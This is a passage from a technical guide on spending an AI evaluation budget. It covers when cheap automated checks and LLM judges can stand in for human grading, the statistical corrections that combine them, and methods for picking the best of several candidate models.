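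Noise in the human results also limits the $R^2$ an automated check can reach. In the earlier example of two checkpoints, honesty scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 and a human evaluation had a standard error of 0.10, so a fifth of the variance in human results would be noise. Even an automated check that gave every model's true score would have an $R^2$ of only about 0.8. The limits come from mathematical functions and chemical data, with budgets equal to 30 to 50 expensive measurements, so they are only a guide for AI evaluation. A developer should not treat an $R^2$ of 0.79 as a failure or 0.81 as a pass.

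### How a bad proxy wastes the budget

Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, tested methods for maximising a function of six variables when the cheap source, at a fifth of the price, was an unrelated function. The standard method for combining both sources never got as close to the maximum as the method that used only the expensive source. The researchers suggest that it needed too many rounds to detect that the sources were unrelated. Even when the irrelevant source cost 80% as much as the real measurement, the combined method spent 82% of its budget on it.

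The surrogate can also rely on a correlation that isn't real. In the standard surrogate, which predicts an expensive score by rescaling the cheap score and adding a correction, Manoj, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks*, give the variance of the prediction as

$$\sigma_H^2(x) = \rho^2\sigma_L^2(x) + \sigma_\delta^2(x)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the automated score, multiplied by the square of the scaling factor $\rho$. The second is the uncertainty about the correction. Repeating an automated check reduces the first term. If the automated and human scores happen to fall close to a straight line for the few candidates that have both, the fitted correction will also be small. The surrogate then predicts human scores with little uncertainty for models that no person has tested, and the acquisition function assigns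 little value to testing them.

With a sample of only six pairs, unrelated automated and human scores have a 16% chance of showing a correlation above 0.5. In the earlier example of a leader and a rival, a correlation of 0.5 made the automated check look about 21 times as valuable per unit as the human evaluation. A developer could therefore spend heavily on a worthless check because of a chance correlation in six pairs.

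Ao and colleagues prove that proxy scores alone cannot guarantee finding the best option, and a similar result holds for these surrogates. *Out-Of-The-Loop Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Sutter, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that use only cheap measurements and leave the expensive one until the end, as a developer does when it screens every model automatically and sends the top scorers to human evaluators. The paper splits the expensive score into a part that the cheap sources reflect and a part that they miss. If the missing part changes which design is best, the search settles on the wrong design however many cheap measurements it makes. For example, if automated checks measure a model's knowledge of biology but not how clearly it guides a confused beginner, running them a thousand times won't identify the model that helps beginners most.

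Their remedy is to add expensive results from earlier projects and describe each project so that the surrogate can learn which projects are relevant. Versions of this method did best on three of five realistic benchmarks. An AI developer could use human results for its previous models in the same way, although Sutter and colleagues point out that it is hard to know in advance how relevant past projects are.

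### A method that limits the damage

Mikkola and colleagues propose a robust method, rMFBO, that can be added to most combined methods based on Gaussian processes. In terms of human evaluations and automated checks, it works as follows:

1. Fit a combined surrogate to all the scores and a human-only surrogate to the human scores.
2. Use the human-only surrogate to choose a candidate for human testing, as if the automated check did not exist. Call this the cautious choice.
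3. Use the combined surrogate to propose the best next measurement of either kind.
4. Accept the proposal only if it meets two conditions. The combined surrogate must already predict the human score of the cautious choice with a standard deviation of at most $c_1$. The proposed measurement must also provide at least $c_2$ of information, per unit of cost, about the highest human score that any candidate could get.
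5. If the proposal fails either condition, have people test the cautious choice and add the result to both surrogates. If it passes, make the proposed measurement and add the result to the combined surrogate. The human-only surrogate instead receives the predicted human score of the cautious choice, as a stand-in for the test that did not happen.
6. Repeat from step 2, but keep enough money for one last human evaluation. Spend it on the candidate with the highest predicted human score among those whose predictions meet the $c_1$ limit.

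The first condition in step 4 matters most. It lets the method skip a human test only when the method can already predict the result fairly precisely, so skipping the test should lose little.

Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" theorem, which compares the method's regret with that of a search that ignores the proxy. With a probability of slightly less than $q$,

$$R_{\text{robust}}(\Lambda+\lambda) \le R_{\text{single}}(\Lambda) + \varepsilon\,\max\{T\hat M d^{\,T+1},\,2\}$$

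where $\Lambda$ is the budget, $\lambda$ is the price of one expensive measurement, $T$ is the number of expensive measurements that the budget covers, and $d$ is the number of variables that describe a design. $\hat M$ is at least 1 and is larger when small changes in the data can greatly alter the next choice. The user picks $\varepsilon$ and $q$, which together determine $c_1$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $q = 0.9$, $c_1$ is about 0.05.

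The $\lambda$ on the left means the robust method gets one more expensive measurement than the search it is compared with. In the 20-candidate example, it would need 19 human evaluations to have a guarantee relative to a search that uses 18.

The last term grows so fast that the guarantee soon becomes meaningless. With 18 evaluations, two variables and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem allows a loss of more than 900,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first few rounds. The bound also assumes that the user knows the correct kernel and can vary designs continuously, which isn't possible when choosing from a list of 20 models.

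A cautious optimiser also uses a good proxy less. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 before any testing. To reduce this to 0.05, an automated check needs a correlation of about 0.97 with the human score. The experiments used a looser threshold, $c_1 = 0.1$, which would require a correlation of about 0.87. If the correlation were lower than that, the method would nearly always choose human testing at first.

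The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With the irrelevant source, the robust method stayed close to the expensive-only search. In another test, the cheap source was the true function with its sign reversed, so it ranked every design backwards. This source would have an $R^2$ of 1, because $R^2$ ignores the direction of a relationship, yet the robust method needed a smaller budget than the standard one to find the best design. When the cheap source was very good, one version of the robust method kept most of the saving, but another fell behind its standard counterpart in the second half of the run.

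These experiments began with five expensive measurements per variable, or 30 for a problem with six variables. The developer has only 18 in total, but could still use the basic idea without the formulas by letting an automated score replace a human test only where earlier human results show that the score predicts the outcome well.

### The wrong scale but the right order

A proxy can be far from the true values and still be useful. *Multifidelity conditional value-at-risk estimation by dimensionally decomposed generalized polynomial chaos-Kriging* (2022) demonstrates this with a wavy test function. Adding 90 to every value, or multiplying every value by 10, leaves the correlation with the original at exactly 1. Shifting the waves sideways reduces the correlation to 0.72.

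Correlation and $R^2$ account for a difference in scale only if it is linear. Suppose people give five models honesty scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and an automated check gives them 0.50, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The check ranks all five correctly, but its $R^2$ is only 0.55, well below the recommended minimum.

*Ordinal transformation* avoids this problem by replacing each approximate score with its rank. In *Efficient Multi-Fidelity Simulation Optimization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) applied it to dividing 37 machines among five work stations in a semiconductor factory, which had 780 possible arrangements. Textbook queueing formulas gave quick but badly biased estimates of production time, while a full simulation was accurate but slow. The formulas still put the arrangements in roughly the right order.

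The method ranks all 780 arrangements by the quick estimate and divides the list into ten groups of 78. It then simulates two randomly chosen arrangements from each group to estimate the group's average and spread. Further simulations go mainly to groups that are close to the leading group or vary a lot. Outside the leading group, each group's share is proportional to $(\sigma/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is its spread and $\delta$ is the distance between its average and the leading group's. If two groups have the same spread but one is twice as far behind, the one further behind gets a quarter as many simulations.

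The method needed about 65 full simulations to find an arrangement with a production time of 2,450. The same allocation rule needed about 75 when the grouping did not use the quick estimates. This modest 13% saving came from estimates with a large bias that nobody had to model or correct. Li, Liu and colleagues note that research of this kind treats quick estimates as practically free.

Xu and colleagues advise against simulating only the top group, because the size of the bias is unknown. A developer could follow the same plan by ranking its 20 candidates on the automated honesty check, dividing them into four groups of five and having people test two from each group. This would use eight of the 18 human evaluations and leave ten for the most promising groups. Doing the same for all three objectives would take 24 evaluations in the first round alone, so the method fits the budget only if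 one objective matters most.

However, ranking the models doesn't show whether any of them meets a pass mark. In the five-model example, the check gives 0.96 to a model that people score at 0.3.

### High correlation, wrong winner

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that a proxy may fail among the best designs, and this can happen even when the overall correlation is very high. Suppose an automated check ranks 20 candidates correctly, except that it reverses the order of the best five. Its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.97, but the model it ranks first is only the fifth best. A check that ranks the best three correctly and reverses the order of the other 17 has a rank correlation of −0.23, yet it ranks the best model first.

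In *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Errington and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.998 between the cheap and expensive scores of 608 porous materials. But when they ran the expensive simulation on the materials with the highest cheap scores, the best one fell 4.52 short of the true best. Their best surrogate reduced the shortfall to 0.41. Only two materials came within 1% of the optimum, so mistakes about them hardly affected the correlation. For polarisability, where $R^2$ was almost the same, choosing the candidates with the highest cheap scores worked nearly perfectly.

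They also varied $R^2$ and the overlap between the two top-ten lists separately, in 126 artificial versions of the polarisability task. Neural networks trained on the cheap scores and then corrected with expensive ones had a larger advantage over a standard Gaussian process when the overlap was low, whereas $R^2$ made little difference. This suggests that $R^2$ can miss disagreement between the scores that matters when choosing a surrogate. The experiment only compares surrogates, so it doesn't show when to ignore a proxy altogether.

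Engineers used to recommend discarding any cheap source with a low overall correlation with the expensive one. *Bifidelity Surrogate Modelling* (2022), however, finds that such a source can be valuable if it is often accurate locally. *Characterising Harmful Data Sources When Constructing Multi-Fidelity Surrogate Models* (Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles, 2024) explains that earlier work could miss this because researchers usually built test problems in which the cheap source had the same accuracy everywhere. Earlier studies of harmful sources had also judged them with far more data than a practitioner would have, so the 2024 paper looks for warning signs in small samples.

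The overall correlation also depends on which candidates the developer includes. Suppose a check has a typical random error of 0.05. Among varied models whose human scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, its $R^2$ is 0.94. Among fine-tuned versions of one model, whose human scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, its $R^2$ is 0.50, although its error is the same. A high correlation across many companies' models is therefore weak evidence that the check can rank one developer's 20 candidates.

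A developer should compare automated and human scores on the candidates where errors would change its decision. These are the few that the automated check ranks highest if the developer wants the best model, and those near the safety threshold if it wants to find dangerous ones.

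## How much human grading does the evaluation of one model need?

To evaluate a model by human standards, people can grade only a random sample of its outputs, and the developer can use those grades to correct an automated judge's scores on a much larger set.

In the 20-candidate example, each human evaluation has so far been a single purchase of 50 units. Suppose an honesty evaluation consists of 25 expert grades at 2 units each, with 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one. If the model is honest half the time, each grade has a variance of 0.25, and the average of 25 grades has a standard error of 0.10, as in the earlier examples. The judge scores an answer for 0.02 units, so a 1-unit automated check covers 50 answers. Uplift trials do not divide into separate grades this way, because their result is a difference between two groups of people.

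### Correcting a judge with a random sample

A judge's scores can be misleading on their own, even if the judge usually agrees with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can still put a model's pass rate 15 percentage points too high or too low if all of its mistakes go in the same direction.

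To see how the correction works, suppose the judge scores 950 answers and gives them an average of 0.82. Experts grade another 50 answers, chosen at random, and the judge scores these too. The experts' average is 0.66 and the judge's is 0.80, so the average human-minus-judge difference is −0.14. The corrected estimate is 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. In general,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - G_j)$$

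where $G$ is the judge's score, $H$ is the human grade, $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and $n$ is the number that people grade as well.

This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that over many repetitions of the random sampling, it would average out to the score that people would give if they graded everything. The judge's average enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average it cancels:

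$$E[G] + E[H] - E[G] = E[H]$$

The cancellation works however poor the judge is, though a bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If a judge gives every answer a 1, the formula reduces to the average of the 50 human grades. If a judge always gives the opposite of the human grade, the estimate is still unbiased, but the correction has four times the variance of the human grades. The cancellation does require the human-graded answers to be chosen at random. If experts grade the answers that look most interesting, the judge's average error on those answers may differ from its average error on the rest.

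Statisticians call the judge's score a *control variate*, which is a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and so can absorb some of its random variation. Since 2023, the version that uses a machine-learning model's predictions has been known as *prediction-powered inference*. The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(G)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-G)}{n}$$

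More judge scores shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. Only more human grades, or a judge whose scores match human grades more closely, can reduce the second.

The developer can also multiply the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$ in both places where they appear. A weight of zero leaves only the average of the human grades, so the estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as that average. However, a developer with only a few dozen human grades can estimate the best weight only roughly.

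### What share should people grade?

The correction leaves open how to divide the money between people and the judge. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of outputs that people should grade to get the most precise estimate for a given budget. In their set-up, the judge scores every output, and each output has the same probability $p$ of also going to a person. The best value is

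$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}}}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $c_g/c_h$ is the price of a judge's score divided by the price of a human grade. The cheaper the judge, the smaller the share that people should grade.
- MSE is the judge's mean squared error, $E[(H-G)^2]$. For a judge that only passes or fails answers, it equals the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree.
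- $\text{Var}(H)$ is the variance of the human grades. For pass-or-fail grades it is at most 0.25, when half the answers pass.
- $\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}$ is larger when the judge's errors are small compared with the natural variation between answers.

If the MSE is at least $c_h/(c_h+c_g)$ times $\text{Var}(H)$, the best share for humans to grade is 100%, and the developer should not pay for the judge.

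The square root comes from a trade-off. For a fixed budget, the error variance is proportional to the cost per output multiplied by the variance per output:

$$(c_h p + c_g)\left(\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}+\frac{\text{MSE}}{p}\right)$$

Raising $p$ uses more of the budget on each output, so the developer can evaluate fewer of them. Lowering $p$ makes the correction noisier, because each graded output represents $1/p$ outputs. Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $p$: $c_h p(\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE})$ and $c_g\text{MSE}/p$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula for $p^*$.

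In the honesty example, the price ratio is 0.02/2 = 0.01 and the variance of the human grades is 0.25. The table shows what 50 units can buy:

| Judge's MSE | Share people grade | Answers the judge scores | Answers people grade | Standard error | Error variance compared with human grading alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 100% | 0 | 25 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 8% | about 273 | about 22 | 0.071 | 50% |
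| 0.20 | 20% | about 119 | about 24 | 0.094 | 88% |

With a good judge, the developer gives up three human grades and gets the precision of about 50 human grades. A judge that is wrong on a fifth of the answers saves only 12%, even though it costs a hundredth as much as a person.

The exact share of answers that people grade matters less than the quality of the judge. If the developer plans for an MSE of 0.10 but the true figure is 0.20, people will grade 8% of the answers instead of the optimal 20%, and the saving will be 8% instead of 12%. But with an MSE of 0.30, the same plan would give an error variance a third higher than human grading alone, unless the developer reduced the weight on the judge afterwards.

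A constant offset also adds to the MSE. If a judge scores every answer 0.3 too high, the MSE rises by 0.09. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate their judges before applying the rule, which can remove such offsets.

Judges save less when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. Suppose people would pass 95% of a model's answers, so the variance of their grades is 0.0475. A judge that passes every answer would agree with them 95% of the time but provide no information. A judge that agrees with them 96% of the time has an MSE of 0.04. Under the formula, people would then grade 23% of the answers, and the saving would be only 8%. When half the answers pass, a judge with 90% agreement saves much more.

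### Sending people the answers the judge is unsure about

A judge may be reliable on some answers and close to guessing on others. The active version of the rule therefore sends an output to a person with probability proportional to $\sqrt{u(x)}$, where $u(x)$ is the judge's expected squared error on output $x$. When $u(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the output always goes to a person. To keep the estimate unbiased, the formula divides each human-minus-judge difference by that output's probability of selection.

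Suppose the judge's overall MSE is still 0.10, but 0.01 on the easy half of the answers and 0.19 on the hard half. At the same prices, people should grade 2.6% of the easy answers and 11% of the hard ones. The error variance falls to 38% of what human grading alone would give, compared with 50% if every answer is equally likely to be selected. If the judge were equally reliable on all answers, the active version would have no advantage.

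Every output must have some chance of going to a person, because otherwise the estimate would miss the judge's confident mistakes. These mistakes also make the estimate noisy. In this example, an easy answer that a person grades counts about 39 times, so one large disagreement between the person and the judge on such an answer can shift the result a lot.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rules on 1,073 comparisons between two older language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, to estimate how often GPT-4 gave the better answer. The cheap judge was a small model, Gemma-3 4B. The expensive grade was the majority verdict from ten runs of a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so this test involved no human grading. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive grader alone. The researchers also tested a subset containing only the comparisons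 on which the small judge was most or least certain. The active rule then needed about 50% of the budget, but its advantage over choosing outputs with equal probability was larger.

Results were weaker in a test with human labels. People had marked whether a question-answering system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited, and a language model estimated whether the document supported each answer. Both rules improved on human grading alone, but the active rule was only slightly better than equal-probability selection because the language model's stated uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. A hypothetical rule based on where the mistakes actually occurred often did much better, so better estimates of uncertainty could increase the savings.

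The rules also have a cold-start problem, because the developer needs to know the judge's error and the variance of the human grades before it has any human grades. In the test with human labels, the researchers used expensive grades for the first 200 examples to set the rule. In the 20-candidate example, 200 grades for one objective on one model would cost 400 units, as much as eight of the 18 human evaluations. The grades would still count towards the estimate, but their average alone would have a standard error of 0.035, so the developer might no longer need the judge.

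The alternative is to reuse settings from similar data. In the comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, the settings came from comparisons between other models, and the savings were larger than when the expensive grader scored the first 200 examples. A developer could use expert grades of its previous model to decide how many of a new model's answers to send to people. If the judge makes different mistakes on the new model, the plan will be less efficient, but the estimate will still be unbiased because the correction uses fresh human grades.

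### Calibrating a cheap judge against a stronger one

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, add a step before the correction. They fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the grade that a more expensive reference would be expected to give. The curve may only rise or stay level as the judge's score rises, and it can also account for the length of an answer, since judges often favour long ones. Their rule for dividing the budget is

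$$\frac{m^*}{n^*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_S}{c_Y}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}}$$

where $m^*$ is the number of reference grades, $n^*$ is the number of judge scores, and $c_Y$ and $c_S$ are their prices. The term $\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2$ measures the uncertainty from having few reference grades to fit the curve, and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$ measures the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts. This is the same square-root rule as before, with $\sigma_{\text{cal}}^2$ in place of the MSE and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2$ in place of $\text{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}$.

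A developer can check its allocation by comparing the share of the variance that comes from calibration with the share of the budget that goes to reference grades. The two shares are equal at the optimum. In the researchers' experiment with 1,000 prompts and 50 reference grades, calibration caused about 90% of the variance, but the reference grades used only about 44% of the budget. By their formula, they should have collected reference grades for 17% of the answers instead of 5%.

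The experiment used 4,961 prompts and five versions of Llama models, one of which was instructed to be unhelpful. On average across all sample sizes and shares of reference grades, the method put 94% of pairs of models in the right order. With about 5,000 prompts and reference grades for 5% of them, it ordered 99% of pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of grading everything with the reference. One passage of the paper reports the 14-fold saving with the 94% figure instead.

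These numbers overstate the method's benefit for evaluating one model. The saving is 14-fold when the curve is fitted once and used for all five models, but 8.8-fold for one model. Even the raw judge put 91% of pairs in the right order. The baseline also may use far more reference grades than the task needs. If the two variances in the formula add up to the variance of the reference grades, as they do in the earlier rule, the error variance at equal cost would be only about 20% lower with the 5% share and about 40% lower with the 17% share.

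The reference grades also came from a model rather than a human. GPT-5 provided them, and it is a stronger model from the same company as the cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, with the same grading instructions. If both models overlook the same kind of dishonest answer, the corrected scores will contain that error too. A second experiment, on computer code, is better evidence because unit tests determined whether each program worked. Using 49 test results reduced the typical error by 18% compared with the raw judge, 97 reduced it by 32%, and 244 reduced it by 60%.

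The correction improved the confidence intervals more than the ranking. In the Llama experiment, the 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 runs, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

A developer that fits the curve on one model and applies it to another loses the guarantee that comes from sampling the new model's own answers. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend checking the curve against 50 to 200 reference grades for each new model. In their experiment, the curve worked for three of the four other models but scored the unhelpful one 0.31 too high. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own computer code, the calibrated score was 0.065 too high. At 2 units per grade, even the smallest recommended check would take 100 units per objective, twice as many as a whole human evaluation in the example.

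### When does a judge cost more than it saves?

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a break-even condition for a different correction, which is based on the judge's error rates. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $\alpha$ the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, and $q$ the share of all answers that it accepts. The model's true accuracy is then

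$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

People grade some answers to estimate $s$ and $\alpha$, and the judge scores a larger set to estimate $q$. This costs less than direct human grading at the same precision if

$$\left(\sqrt{A}+\sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_H}D}\right)^2 < \theta(1-\theta)$$

with

$$A = \frac{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2}{(s-\alpha)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{q(1-q)}{(s-\alpha)^2}$$

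$c_L$ is the price of a judge's score, $c_H$ is the price of a human grade, and $\theta(1-\theta)$ is the variance of a human grade. $A$ and $D$ reflect the uncertainty about the judge's error rates and its acceptance rate, respectively. They grow quickly if the judge accepts incorrect answers almost as often as correct ones, because $s-\alpha$ is then small. The condition does not depend on the target precision, so a judge that costs more than it saves in a small evaluation also does so in a large one.

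Choi and colleagues had eight language models judge each other's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of a judge with another model could reduce the number of human grades needed, even if the judge's scores were free. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, none could. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human grades as grading without a judge. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

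At October 2026 prices, each of the six successful pairings would save money if a human grade cost more than a break-even price, which ranges from $0.09 to $21.55. The highest break-even price would pay for only about 13 minutes of an expert's time at an assumed $100 an hour. The other 50 pairings would not save money at any price of human grading.

Much of this pessimism comes from the method of correction. It uses human grades only to learn about the judge and ignores what they reveal directly about the model. The table compares it with the human-minus-judge correction for the honesty example, assuming that the judge makes mistakes equally often on honest and dishonest answers:

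| Judge's agreement with people | Cost with human-minus-judge differences | Cost with error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 88% | 225% |

Both costs are percentages of the cost of human grading alone at the same precision. The break-even condition also understates the cost of the error-rate method, because it leaves out the cost of finding enough incorrect answers to estimate $\alpha$.

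Landesberg and Narayan found a similar gap in an experiment that gave each method the same number of expensive labels. Their calibrated intervals were ±0.015, and those from an error-rate correction were ±0.136. However, the error-rate correction was more robust to differences in pass rate between the calibration sample and the test set. When the calibration sample had a pass rate of 30% or 70% and the test set had one of about 51%, the calibrated estimate was off by 0.14, while the error-rate estimate stayed close to the truth.

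A developer can also save some human grading without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's own stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 grades, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points, whereas simple random sampling would give about 2.8. Taking the same number from every group increased the error to 4.56 points because it used too many grades on small groups. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, since they only determine the groups. These experiments used the benchmark's answer key in place of human graders, who can make mistakes or disagree.

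### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

Even if a judge's scores were free and unlimited, they would not replace most human grading of a model that is at least as good as the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, the best unbiased estimate is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many human grades as the developer actually has, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 whenever

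$$0.5 \le \text{agreement} \le b$$

where agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and people give the same verdict, and $b$ is the share of the model's answers that people would pass. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human grades.

For example, suppose a model has a pass rate of 90%, and two judges each agree with people 90% of the time. The first judge catches every failure but also rejects an equal number of good answers. With that judge, 100 human grades are worth up to 180. The second judge misses half the failures and rejects as many good answers as it misses failures. With that one, 100 grades are worth at most about 125.

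The proof assumes that people grade a uniformly random sample and that the estimate uses only the two sets of scores, without modelling how they depend on the prompt. The active rule does not sample uniformly, so it could in principle do better. Sampling separately from groups of similar prompts could also help, but in the researchers' tests it rarely beat the factor of two for frontier models. A similar limit applies under prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts. The limit may not apply if judging an answer is much easier than producing one, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

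In experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the limit. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, with human experts as the reference, it did not quite double the value of the human grades for any of them. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, pass-or-fail judging more than doubled that value only when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. These models are now old, but the mathematical limit does not depend on their age.

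The same limit can apply to a safety test even if the judge is more capable than the model, because whether it applies depends only on the agreement rate and the pass rate. If people would fail 2% of a model's answers and the judge is wrong about 3%, the agreement rate of 97% is below the pass rate of 98%, so the judge can at most double the value of the human grades. If the judge is wrong about only 0.5%, a quarter of the model's failure rate, it can multiply their value by at most eight.

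## Can cheap scores identify the best of several models?

Cheap scores can reduce the number of human grades a developer needs to choose the best model, but they cannot guarantee the right choice by themselves. Statisticians call this kind of problem *best-arm identification*. There is a finite list of options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and each measurement of an arm gives its true average plus random error. The aim is to find the arm with the highest average, so the developer needs to measure the others only until they are clearly behind.

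This problem has two versions. With a *fixed budget*, the developer decides how many measurements to make and tries to minimise the chance of a wrong choice. With *fixed confidence*, it decides what chance of error to accept, such as 5%, and keeps measuring until the chance is that low, without knowing in advance how many measurements it will need. The developer with 20 candidates and 1,000 units has a fixed budget.

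In both versions, the difficulty depends on how far each rival trails the best option. A common measure is

$$H = \sum_{i\neq\text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one. A rival that trails by 0.2 adds 25 to the total, and one that trails by 0.1 adds 100. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, give a value of 966 for 154 models on AlpacaEval, a chatbot test. Removing GPT-4 Turbo, the clear winner (and also the judge), raised it to 4,462 because the remaining leaders were much closer together.

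### Dropping weak candidates early

*Successive halving* divides the budget equally between rounds, shares each round's measurements equally among the surviving candidates, and drops the worse half after each round. Suppose the developer cares only about honesty and spends the 900 units reserved for human evaluations on single expert grades. At 2 units each, it can afford 450. Going from 20 candidates to one takes five rounds, so each round has up to 90 grades:

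| Round | Candidates | New grades for each | Total new grades | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 90 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 45 | 90 | 1 |

Each finalist gets 106 grades, whereas an equal split gives every candidate 22. If the best model is honest in 80% of its answers and each of the other 19 in 60%, the schedule finds the best model roughly 70% of the time, even if each round uses only the grades collected in that round. The equal split finds it about 56% of the time. But the equal split can finish in ten days, while five rounds take 50 days if each needs the usual ten.

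Most of the risk is in the first round. With only four grades per candidate, the best model has about a 19% chance of being among the ten the developer drops.

Zhou and colleagues use UCB-E, a more flexible method that has no rounds. After each result, it adds a bonus to each option's average score and next measures the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option gets more measurements, so an option that looks bad after a few soon stops getting more. UCB-E and a variant that predicts missing scores from similar questions found the best model or prompt with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. The study determined the best option by a full evaluation with an answer key or an automated judge, so the result shows how to reduce automated testing but not whether people would have picked the same model.

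### Two worlds with the same judge scores

A developer might replace the risky first round with an automated check, which can cover all 20 candidates for 20 units. But Ao and colleagues use two imaginary worlds to prove that judge scores alone cannot guarantee the right choice when the bias can differ between candidates by any amount.

There are two models, and in both worlds the judge gives each model a score of 0 on half its answers and 1 on the other half. Human grades depend on which model is better:

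| | Human grade when the judge gives 0 | Human grade when the judge gives 1 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worse model | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Model A is better in the first world, and model B is better in the second. The judge's scores have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so a rule that uses only those scores must choose A with the same probability, $p$, in each. It is wrong with probability $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so the rule does no better than a coin toss in at least one world. Collecting more scores doesn't help, because they would also have the same distribution in both worlds.

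Within each model, the judge's score predicts the human grade perfectly, since the grade is always 0.8 higher when the judge gives a 1. A judge can therefore tell a model's good answers from its bad ones perfectly and still be useless for comparing models. If these are the only two possible worlds, one human grade is enough to tell which one holds.

The proof assumes that the judge's bias can differ by any amount between candidates. If the developer knew that the bias differed by at most 0.1 between any two candidates, it could safely drop a model whose average judge score, over enough answers, was 0.3 below the leader's. But it would need human results to justify that limit.

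### Using human grades to correct the choice

Ao and colleagues also show that human grades can mislead if the developer chooses which answers to grade and then simply averages the results. Suppose a judge scores half of a model's answers highly and half poorly, and people would pass 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, so the true pass rate is 70%. If experts grade 10% of the high-scoring answers and 50% of the low-scoring ones, 57% of the answers they see will pass. A rival with a true pass rate of 65% in both groups would look better, and grading more answers in the same proportions would not change that.

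Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, avoids this with the same correction as the active grading rule: it divides each human-minus-judge difference by the probability that the answer went to a person. It works as follows:

1. Have the judge score one answer from every candidate, and send each answer to a person with a fixed minimum probability.
2. Compute each candidate's corrected average and a confidence interval around it.
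3. Call the candidate with the highest corrected average the leader. The challenger is the other candidate whose interval reaches highest.
4. If the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others, stop and choose the leader.
5. Otherwise, have the judge score a new answer from both the leader and the challenger. Decide at random whether a person also grades each one, with a probability that can depend on the judge's score but never falls below the minimum.
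6. Return to step 2, occasionally sampling every candidate as well.

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error, the algorithm picks the best candidate at least 95% of the time. The intervals remain valid however often the developer checks the results, and the algorithm eventually stops if one candidate is strictly the best. It needs no assumption about the judge's bias, but it assumes human grades are correct. It also works when human grades arrive late, as long as the developer widens the intervals to cover every possible value of the pending grades.

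This guarantee requires far more human grading than a safety team's budget allows. With 20 candidates, a 5% chance of error and a minimum grading probability of 10%, the interval for a candidate would still be about ±0.57 after the judge had scored 10,000 of its answers and people had graded about 1,000 of them. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an interval this wide gives almost no information. It is so wide because it allows for the worst case, in which the judge is completely wrong on the graded answers and each of them counts ten times.

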